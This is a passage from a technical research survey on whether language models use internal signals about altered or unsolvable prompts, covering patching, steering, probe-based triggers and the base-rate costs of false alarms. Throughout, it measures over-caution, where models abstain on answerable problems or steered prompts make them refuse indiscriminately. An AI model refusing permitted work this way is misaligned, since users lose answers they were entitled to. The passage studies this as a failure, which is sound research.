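The successful patch in Qwen3-14B used a donor state from a prompt that states the constraint, but the probe found its signal in prompts that leave the constraint unstated. Even this patch therefore does not test the signal that the probe found. To test whether that weaker signal contributes to the answer, a researcher could patch in the opposite direction, from the Removed prompt into the Active run. If driving became less likely, something in the original Active state had been supporting it. The two prompts would have to be a minimal pair, or the patch would also bring in a different errand.

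### Steering towards a correction

*Knowing but Not Correcting* tested two steering methods on the 134 requests where Qwen3.5-9B went along with a false claim that it had corrected in the bare version.

The first method computes a *correction direction* from 30 separate pairs of prompts:

d = average of [h(bare request) − h(fuller request)],

where h is the last prompt token's state at layer 11. The researchers scaled d to length 1 and added ten times that vector to the state of the latest token at every step of the answer. For LLaMA3.1-8B they used a multiplier of three.

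The second method needs no example pairs. It finds the tokens that the last token attends to much more in late layers than in early ones. These are usually the tokens of the false claim. It then adds the average direction of those tokens' final-layer states to the state that predicts each new word.

The researchers also measured accuracy on 233 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects.

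| Intervention | Corrections, Qwen3.5-9B | MMLU-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B | Corrections, LLaMA3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro, LLaMA3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 77.6% | 39.6% | 21.4% |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 20.6% |
| Correction direction | 58.2% | 61.0% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
| Amplified claim | 32.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

Qwen starts at zero because the researchers selected requests it had failed to correct. Its figures include replies that expressed some doubt but still continued with the false claim, whereas LLaMA's include only full corrections. The correction direction lowered Qwen's MMLU-Pro score by 16.6 points. The gains on that test are hard to interpret, partly because the researchers excluded answers that reached the length limit, and an intervention can change which answers are excluded.

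A random direction of the same length produced corrections in 10% of a sample of 20 requests, compared with 50% for the correction direction. The effect therefore depends on which direction is used, not only on disturbing the model.

It is less clear that the direction d represents the model's recognition of an error. Adding d may restore corrections by making the model behave as if the fuller prompt's instructions about format, length and scope were absent. Checking whether the steered replies still followed the requested format and length would help test this, but the paper's measures of text quality cover only repetition and variety of wording.

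Computing the direction from true and false claims inside the same fuller prompt would avoid this problem. For the Tesla request, the state for the 2012 version would be subtracted from the state for the 2008 version. Averaging such differences over many requests would give the direction.

The effect also depended on the layer. In the same sample of 20, corrections peaked at 50% when the researchers steered at layer 11 and fell to 5% at layer 31. They conclude that the decision forms in the middle of the network. But they used a push of the same length at every layer, and hidden states usually grow longer with depth, so the later pushes were probably weaker relative to the hidden states. Repetition in the replies fits this explanation, since it was highest when they steered at layer 3 and back to its normal level at layer 31.

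The second method adds a vector at the last layer. No later layer can process the vector, so its only direct effect is to shift the probabilities of the next word. Any correction must come through the words this produces, which become part of the model's input as it continues. The method corrected 43.0% of cases with wrong details about real things, but only 14.5% of cases with invented events.

All 134 requests contain a false claim, so the correction rates cannot show whether steering made the model more accurate about errors or more inclined to object to anything. A steered model might also dispute the Tesla request if the year in it were correct. Without results for true claims, the experiment supports the conclusion that an intervention can produce corrections, but does not rule out greater caution as the explanation.

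### Steering along the solvability direction

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* steered Qwen3-4B Instruct on 280 unsolvable problems and, as a control, 280 solvable ones. It pushed the model's hidden states along the solvability direction, the verbalization direction and a combination of the two, scaling each push to the typical magnitude of the hidden states at the chosen layer.

On solvable problems, the model normally abstained 1% of the time. Steering the model strongly along the verbalization direction or the combination raised this to roughly 60–80%, as we would expect if steering had mainly made it more cautious.

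The researchers then applied the push only at tokens where the solvability probe gave a probability above 50% that the problem was unsolvable. This largely avoided the false abstentions while still raising abstention on unsolvable problems. However, the probe now determined when to intervene and the push caused the refusal, so the combination could work even if the model never used the solvability signal on its own.

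Steering along the solvability direction may also work by moving the state along the verbalization direction. The cosine between the two was 0.473 in Qwen3-4B Instruct, so a push of length 1 along the first moves the state by 0.473 along the second. In Qwen3-30B Instruct, where the cosine was 0.647, the solvability direction alone worked best once the probe controlled the timing. To test for this, a researcher could remove the overlap. If k and v are the two directions, each of length 1, the part of k that is independent of v is

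k′ = k − (k·v)v.

If steering along k′ still made the model abstain on unsolvable problems, the effect could not come from pushing the model directly along the verbalization direction.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 31B, steering moved the hidden states as intended but did not change how often the models abstained at any strength the researchers tried. They conclude that these directions do not drive abstention in the two models. This is stronger evidence than one failed patch because it covers several strengths and directions, but the researchers tested only one layer in each model. The verbalization direction may also partly reflect verdicts the model had already written, and steering along such a direction would not necessarily produce a verdict.

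*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* cites two earlier studies with apparently opposite results. In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal and colleagues found that steering along the belief direction left final solutions unchanged, and they propose that one part of the computation assesses the problem and another carries out the solution. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva could control abstention by adding or removing a direction.

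These results are compatible because the studies chose their directions differently. Sanyal and colleagues used a direction that predicted solvability. Lavi, Milo and Geva picked directions by how strongly adding them affected abstention, so some of their success follows from the selection. Their result shows that a direction can control whether the model declines to answer, but that direction need not depend on the model recognizing that information is missing.

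Removing a direction is more informative about what the model does without help. If deleting a direction makes a model answer questions it would otherwise decline, that direction contributed to its ordinary refusals. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* reports a similar result from Slobodkin and colleagues, who found that erasing the part of the hidden state that separated answerable from unanswerable questions made models worse at abstaining. These two experiments are the best evidence here for the first conclusion, that the signal contributed to the answer. But they concern refusals the models already made. When a model invents an answer, the same signal may be too weak to matter, or something else may outweigh it.

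### Caution without steering

Ordinary prompts can also make a model more cautious without making it better at judging when caution is needed. Li and colleagues tested four prompts on ten models, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked the model to list preconditions. Averaged over the models, accuracy on Active prompts rose by 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on which of the four was used, while accuracy on Removed prompts fell by 42 to 48 points.

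These figures suggest that the prompts led the models to apply constraints almost everywhere. The size of the fall needs checking, though, because the paper lists an impossible accuracy of −0.02 on Removed prompts in a related experiment on reasoning length, so at least one of its Removed scores is wrong. The general pattern is more credible because *The Model Says Walk* also found, on better-matched pairs, that corrective prompts rarely improved selectivity.

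Patching and steering studies can report selectivity too. If an intervention raises the probability of driving from 0.5 to 0.9 for the car wash and from 0.1 to 0.5 for the gift card, selectivity stays at 0.4, even though the car-wash prompts alone would show a large improvement.

### Competition between recall and the prompt

Li and colleagues describe the car-wash failure as a routing problem, in which the signal does not reach the decision. The signal may instead reach the decision but be outweighed. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, describes research with Ortu and others on this kind of conflict in GPT-2, which they call a *competition of mechanisms*. If a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks which city it is in, a mechanism that recalls facts from training favours "Paris", while one that copies from the prompt favours "Rome".

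Earlier research had mostly studied one such mechanism at a time. Jin and colleagues traced how different parts of the model affected the scores of the competing answers, and then changed attention weights. They found positions where changing these weights controlled how strongly a mechanism acted.

Rana's experiments with forbidden words are consistent with such a competition in a larger model, since attention and the feed-forward network in the last layer pushed the forbidden word's score in opposite directions.

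For the infertile rabbits, a competition and a routing failure predict different results if a researcher weakens the recalled answer. Suppose the growth series has log-odds of +5 in both cases:

| Explanation | Recall | Altered detail | Total | Total with recall cut by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detail is outweighed | +9 | −4 | +5 | −0.4 |
| The detail has no effect | +5 | 0 | +5 | +2 |

If the infertility was affecting the model's output all along, weakening recall makes the constant population slightly more likely than the growth series; otherwise, the growth series remains more likely. The researcher would need to weaken recall in the same way on the ordinary problem and the version with hares, because the intervention might just damage the model's ability to produce the series. In both versions, the log-odds of the growth series over the constant population should stay positive.

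The rabbit example is harder than the Eiffel Tower example in one respect, because the model has to infer from the infertility that the population stays constant, whereas it only has to copy "Rome" from the prompt. Weakening the recalled answer would not help a model that had never made that inference.

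## Using the signal to ask or abstain

Even if an internal signal does not affect a model's answer, software outside the model can still use it. The software can read the hidden states while the model runs and, when the signal is strong enough, make the model reread the prompt, ask the user a question or decline to answer. Detecting a change does not show which of these responses is right.

### Solve, ask or abstain

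| Prompt | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci's problem with hares | Give the usual growth series |
| Fibonacci's problem with a permanently infertile pair | Solve it as stated, with a constant population |
| Ants that "randomly pick the clockwise direction" | Ask whether all the ants walk clockwise |
| Fibonacci's problem without the breeding rate | Ask for the rate |
| License plates whose two letters must be both different and the same | Decline to give a count and point out the contradiction |

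"Permanently infertile" is clear, so the model should take it literally. The ants prompt is odd enough that it could be a mistake, and its two readings have different answers (0 and 3/4), so it is useful to ask which one the user meant. When the breeding rate is missing, the model should ask for it if someone can reply, and otherwise abstain.

A detector of deviation should respond to all five prompts, so its alarm cannot be used to choose among these responses. A detector of consequence would not respond to the hares prompt, and a detector of unsolvable problems might pick out the last two rows. But no detector could tell from the prompt alone whether the ants prompt contains a mistake, because a puzzle-setter who wrote it on purpose and a student who miscopied it could send the same text. The model's hidden states would then be identical.

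Instead of asking or abstaining, the model can sometimes answer and state how it interpreted the question, for instance by writing that the chance of a collision is zero if all the ants walk clockwise. This gives the user one more sentence to read. It is less suitable when the model is about to take an action that is hard to reverse.

### How a trigger works

A trigger based on a probe has four steps:

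1. As the model processes the prompt or writes its working, the software saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
2. A probe trained in advance turns that state into a score, usually a probability.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the model continues as usual. If it is above, the software makes the model reread the prompt, ask a question or decline.

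*Sensitivity* is the share of altered prompts that raise an alarm, and *specificity* is the share of ordinary prompts that do not. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity but lowers specificity by producing more false alarms.

If the software checks the model repeatedly as it writes, false alarms accumulate. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per check, twenty independent checks would give an ordinary prompt a 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% chance of at least one alarm. Checks on the same response are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but researchers should still measure false alarms per response rather than per check.

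The score is also a single number, so it does not identify which detail changed. To ask a useful question, the model must find that detail itself, which is hardest when a condition is missing.

### Rechecking after a corrupted step

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built a trigger of this kind for arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong value, such as one ten times too large, and let the model continue. Their probes separated corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models. But the same probes could not predict which corrupted problems the model would get wrong after getting them right without the corruption (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The trigger could therefore detect that an earlier step was wrong, but not whether the final answer needed correcting.

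They set the threshold where sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate was highest, a common choice known as Youden's rule. When the probe fired, they tried one of three responses:

- *Reprompt*: add a fixed instruction to recheck.
- *Replace the previous step*: have the model write that step again, and continue from the new version.
- *Branch and pick*: sample several continuations and keep the one with the lowest probe score.

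The table adds up their results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 problems with five types of injected error.

| Response | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Branch and pick | 4 | 1 |

The net gain from replacing the previous step came entirely from wrong units, such as hours in place of minutes, where it corrected seven answers and spoiled one. On the other four types of error, it corrected 14 and spoiled 15. Branch and pick also corrected four answers in Llama-3.1-8B without spoiling any, but Goel and colleagues estimate that it makes the model about ten times as expensive to run. They write in their abstract that reprompting spoils correct answers about as often as it rescues wrong ones, but in their detailed results it did neither.

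The gains were small partly because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even with no injected error, so many wrong answers had other causes. All 65 problems contained an error, so the counts also leave out the effect each response would have after a false alarm.

Two of these responses could make the answer to an altered puzzle worse, because the abnormal word is correct. If the model rewrote that part of the rabbit problem, it might well make the rabbits fertile again. If the software chose the continuation with the weakest sign of deviation, it would favour reasoning that dismisses the infertility as temporary. Reprompting is safer because it doesn't change the user's words, but it had no effect in this experiment.

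### Monitoring a model as it reasons

Liu and colleagues used their solvability probe to prompt the model to abstain. Their software divides the model's reasoning into segments at cues such as the word "wait". If the probe's running average exceeds a threshold at the end of a segment, the software inserts an instruction. The instruction forbids unstated assumptions, warns that information may be missing, and tells the model to reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything undefined. The method also cuts the reasoning short to keep it from continuing endlessly.

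The table shows results on SUM, the set of edited competition problems. The original prompt already allowed the model to answer "I don't know", and the gains are in addition to any effect of that permission.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems, before | After | Correct on answerable problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
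| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

In the strongest published result on this question, a probe-based trigger raised abstention by 24 to 53 percentage points and lowered accuracy on answerable problems by at most 2.5 points. Most abstentions came with a correct explanation of the flaw, but 12% to 16% did not.

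Some false alarms may not show up in the accuracy figures. If a model wrongly declines an answerable problem that it would have got wrong anyway, its accuracy does not change. Without the method, the models failed 30% to 39% of the answerable problems. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the method flagged answerable problems, but they do report F1 scores of 0.816 to 0.874 for the probes over complete responses. In a test set that is half unanswerable, those scores correspond to false-alarm rates of about 18% and 13%, respectively, if sensitivity and specificity are equal.

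It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the probe. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the inserted instruction alone raised abstention to 43.3%, while the early stop alone raised it to only 26.1% and increased invented answers from 27.8% to 33.4%. The instruction's strict wording therefore produced much of the gain. Isolating the probe's contribution would require inserting the same instruction into every response, or at random points, and counting how many answerable problems the model then declined.

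The ban on unstated assumptions might help with the infertile rabbits, because "temporarily infertile" is an unstated assumption. The rest of the instruction pushes the model towards "I don't know", so an instruction triggered by altered puzzles would need different wording. It could tell the model to list the conditions as written and solve the puzzle using only those.

### Questions put to another model

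Unlike these two systems, the model in *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) can ask questions, and a probe helps decide when it should. However, the questions go to a "teacher" model, and the mathematics problems are unaltered.

The model pauses partway through a solution and drafts several questions. The probe, a small neural network, reads the hidden state before and after each draft and predicts how likely the model is to reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the software sends the question with the highest prediction to the teacher, and the model rewrites the current step using the reply. In the adaptive version, a separate model that grades reasoning steps decides when to run this check.

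The adaptive gate intervened in 539 of 3,839 runs. The model's original majority answer had been wrong in 277 of those (51.4%), so the gate was fairly good at finding errors. But accuracy in the 539 runs rose by only 0.22 percentage points, because the intervention harmed correct solutions as well as repairing wrong ones. In 135 of these runs, all five original attempts had agreed on the right answer, and accuracy in that group fell by 13.8 points. Luo and colleagues suggest that a question signals doubt, which prompts the model to change its answer.

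This is weak evidence about asking users. In most of the experiments the teacher was a copy of the same model with the same information, so it could not say what the problem was meant to be, as a user can. More relevantly, after the model drafted a question, its hidden state had changed in a way that let the probe predict correctness better, even before any reply arrived. A system could draft a question, read the state again, and then decide whether to send the question. However, the probe predicts errors of every kind, and asking the user helps only with those that come from misreading the request.

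### How many alarms would be right

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, half the problems were unanswerable. Altered problems are probably much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose that 2% of prompts contain a change that matters, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The 2% is only an assumption for this example. Out of 10,000 prompts:

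| | Prompts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 200 | 180 |
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 980 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 alarms are right, or about 16%. In general, if π is the share of altered prompts, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity), then

share of alarms that are right = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

For half the alarms to be right, false alarms must be as rare as true ones, so

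f = πs / (1 − π) = (0.02 × 0.9) / 0.98 ≈ 1.8%.

A detector with a high AUROC may still fall well short of this. If the scores for altered and ordinary prompts follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity has an AUROC of about 0.965. Reducing its false-alarm rate to 1.8% without losing sensitivity requires an AUROC of about 0.991. The best probe that Liu and colleagues tested on SUM reached 0.936. Under the same assumptions, for half of its alarms to be correct, that probe would need a threshold so strict that it caught only about 40% of the altered prompts.

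Software could improve these odds by first selecting prompts that resemble a famous puzzle. If 30% of the selected prompts were altered, 79% of the alarms from a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be correct. But the detector would have to keep that accuracy on the selected prompts, and a probe that had mainly learned to recognise puzzles would fail to do so because all of them look like famous puzzles.

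### When a question is worth its cost

Even if most alarms are false, questions can be worthwhile. If p is the chance of a misreading that the question would prevent, L is the cost of that misreading and c is the cost of the question, asking pays when

p × L > c.

The chance p is smaller than the chance that the prompt is altered, because the model may handle the change correctly without help. Suppose that 15.5% of alarms are right, as in the example, and that the model would misread 60% of those prompts. Then p is 0.155 × 0.6, or about 9%. If answering the model's question takes the user 20 seconds, asking is worthwhile when a misreading would waste more than about three and a half minutes. Misreading a riddle asked for fun would probably waste less time than that, but misreading a calculation that someone will build on for a week would waste far more.

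The threshold should also depend on how harmful a misreading is compared with a question. Youden's rule weights sensitivity and the false-alarm rate equally, however rare altered prompts are and however bad a mistake is. If 2% of prompts are altered and the model would misread all of them without asking a question, the rule minimizes the total harm from misreadings and questions only when a misreading is 50 times as harmful as a question. If a misreading is less harmful than that, the threshold should be higher, so that the system asks less often.

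Abstaining needs a separate calculation because it also gives up any correct answer the model would have given. If q is the chance that the answer is right, V the value of a right answer and L the cost of a wrong one, answering pays when

q × V > (1 − q) × L.

When a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer if it is more likely right than wrong. When the harm is nine times as great, it should answer only if q is above 90%. A system that abstained at every alarm in the example would turn away 980 ordinary requests to avoid at most 180 misreadings, so a system usually needs stronger evidence to abstain than to ask a question.

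### Warnings in the prompt

Instead of using a detector, a developer can also add a general warning to every prompt. This can work well for unanswerable questions. In Slobodkin and colleagues' reading-comprehension experiments, a hint that a question might have no answer raised Flan-T5's performance to about the level of the probe.

General prompts have helped much less with unstated constraints. Li and colleagues tried four such prompts in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. The prompts barely raised accuracy when the constraint applied, and mostly made models over-cautious when it did not. With these prompts, models mentioned the constraint in 84% to 96% of responses, and the researchers argue that once a model had mentioned it, the model tended to give the cautious answer whether or not the constraint applied.

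The size of this effect is doubtful because one language model, Qwen3-32B, graded all the answers. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues tested how grading instructions affect the marks GPT-5.4 gives. When the grading prompt included the constraint, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed prompts as wrong. When the prompt included only the question, the correct answer and the response, its marks matched the known choices on all 480 responses. Qwen3-32B's grading prompt for HOB also included the constraint. If the same was true in the study of the four prompts, some of the apparent over-caution may be a grading error.

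*The Model Says Walk* avoids this problem in its own prompt tests because software can score the two-option answers directly. Li and colleagues preregistered twelve comparisons, covering three prompts (think step by step, list preconditions, break the goal into parts) on four models. The changes in selectivity ranged from −0.056 to +0.041, and six of the twelve were negative. The only improvement that remained significant after correction for multiple tests was the gain of 0.041 when DeepSeek R1 broke the goal into parts. These results suggest that general prompts do little good, but usually do much less harm than the model-graded study implies.

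A fourth prompt, outside the registered set, asks the model to imagine that the most salient resource is missing. It had a much larger effect on DeepSeek R1, lowering the model's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 while changing its accuracy on Active prompts by only 0.3 points.

### Triggers that read the text

Some triggers use what the model writes instead of its hidden states. Liu and colleagues compared their probe with a simple trigger that interrupts the model's reasoning at each "wait", requests an immediate answer, and fires if the model replies "I don't know". When either one fires, it inserts the same instruction.

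| Model and problems | Abstained, probe | Abstained, interruption | Correct on answerable, probe | Correct on answerable, interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SUM | 73.9% | 41.6% | 67.3% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, SUM | 78.2% | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, UMWP | 87.3% | 91.3% | 93.7% | 90.0% |

The probe was far better in the oldest of these models. In Qwen3-14B its lead was small, and in Qwen3-8B the interruption produced more abstentions than the probe did on the easier UMWP problems, with some loss of accuracy. The case for reading hidden states is therefore weaker when a model's output can indicate the difficulty.

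Other visible signals did worse on Goel and colleagues' corrupted arithmetic. Measures based on output token probabilities detected the corruption with an AUROC of at most 0.694. When asked to rate their own confidence, the models mostly gave very high or very low ratings, and error rates were similar in both groups.

A detector can also look for conflicts that the model noticed but ignored. Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *Strained Coherence*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the full record of a coding agent's work and flag places where the agent acknowledged a conflict but went on without resolving it. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent, 15 of the 16 flagged runs failed (94%), compared with 13 of the 28 unflagged ones (46%), so the detector missed almost half of the failures. In the flagged runs that failed, the first flagged passage typically came 84% of the way through.

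The detector's 94% precision would not carry over to a setting where problems are rare, because 64% of all the runs failed. It caught 15 of 28 failures and raised one false alarm in 16 successful runs. If only 2% of runs had problems, those rates would make about 15% of its alarms correct, though this estimate depends on a single false alarm. With Gemma4-31B as the agent, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of unflagged runs failed, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thirteen of the 43 Gemma runs contained no written thinking for the detector to read.

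Counting words such as "but", "wait" and "contradicts" worked nearly as well as the Claude detector. Of the 16 Qwen runs with the most of these words, 14 failed, compared with 15 of the 16 runs that the detector flagged.

Pandya and colleagues count a conflict as resolved if the agent gives an explicit argument for one side. On altered puzzles, the detector might therefore fail to flag a model that argues that the rabbits' infertility must be temporary. It would also miss a template answer that never mentions the infertility.

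For famous puzzles, a simpler option may be software that finds the closest match in a library of well-known problems and compares the two texts word by word. It would find deleted sentences as easily as new words, and it could quote the difference in a question to the user. Like any detector of deviation, it would also flag harmless changes such as the hares, so a model would still have to judge whether the difference mattered. The method would not help with puzzles missing from the library.

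### New kinds of change, closed models and real users

Some evidence suggests that probes can detect kinds of changes that were not in their training data. Goel and colleagues trained probes on four types of arithmetic error and tested them on the fifth, and every AUROC was above 0.91. The probes of Liu and colleagues also carried over from SUM to UMWP, but with a threshold of 0.6 for SUM and 0.5 for UMWP. Prompts in ordinary use would not be labelled by the set they resemble, so a system would need one threshold that worked for all of them. Nobody appears to have tested whether a probe trained on missing or contradictory information also responds to an altered famous puzzle that has an answer.

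Users of a closed model generally cannot read its hidden states, so only the company that runs it could use a probe on it. The probe-based triggers described here ran on open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. These results may not hold for larger models, which make different mistakes and may report problems more readily. Li and colleagues propose a learned gate that would determine for each prompt whether to patch in the constraint signal, but they have not built one.

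None of these experiments had a person answer a model's question. A trial with users would have to measure how often their replies correct a misreading, how long they take to reply, and whether they start to dismiss the questions when most are unnecessary. In the example with 2% of prompts altered, about five in six questions would be unnecessary. The trial should also include a group whose system asks equally often but at random, because any question may lead a user to reread the prompt and notice a mistake.
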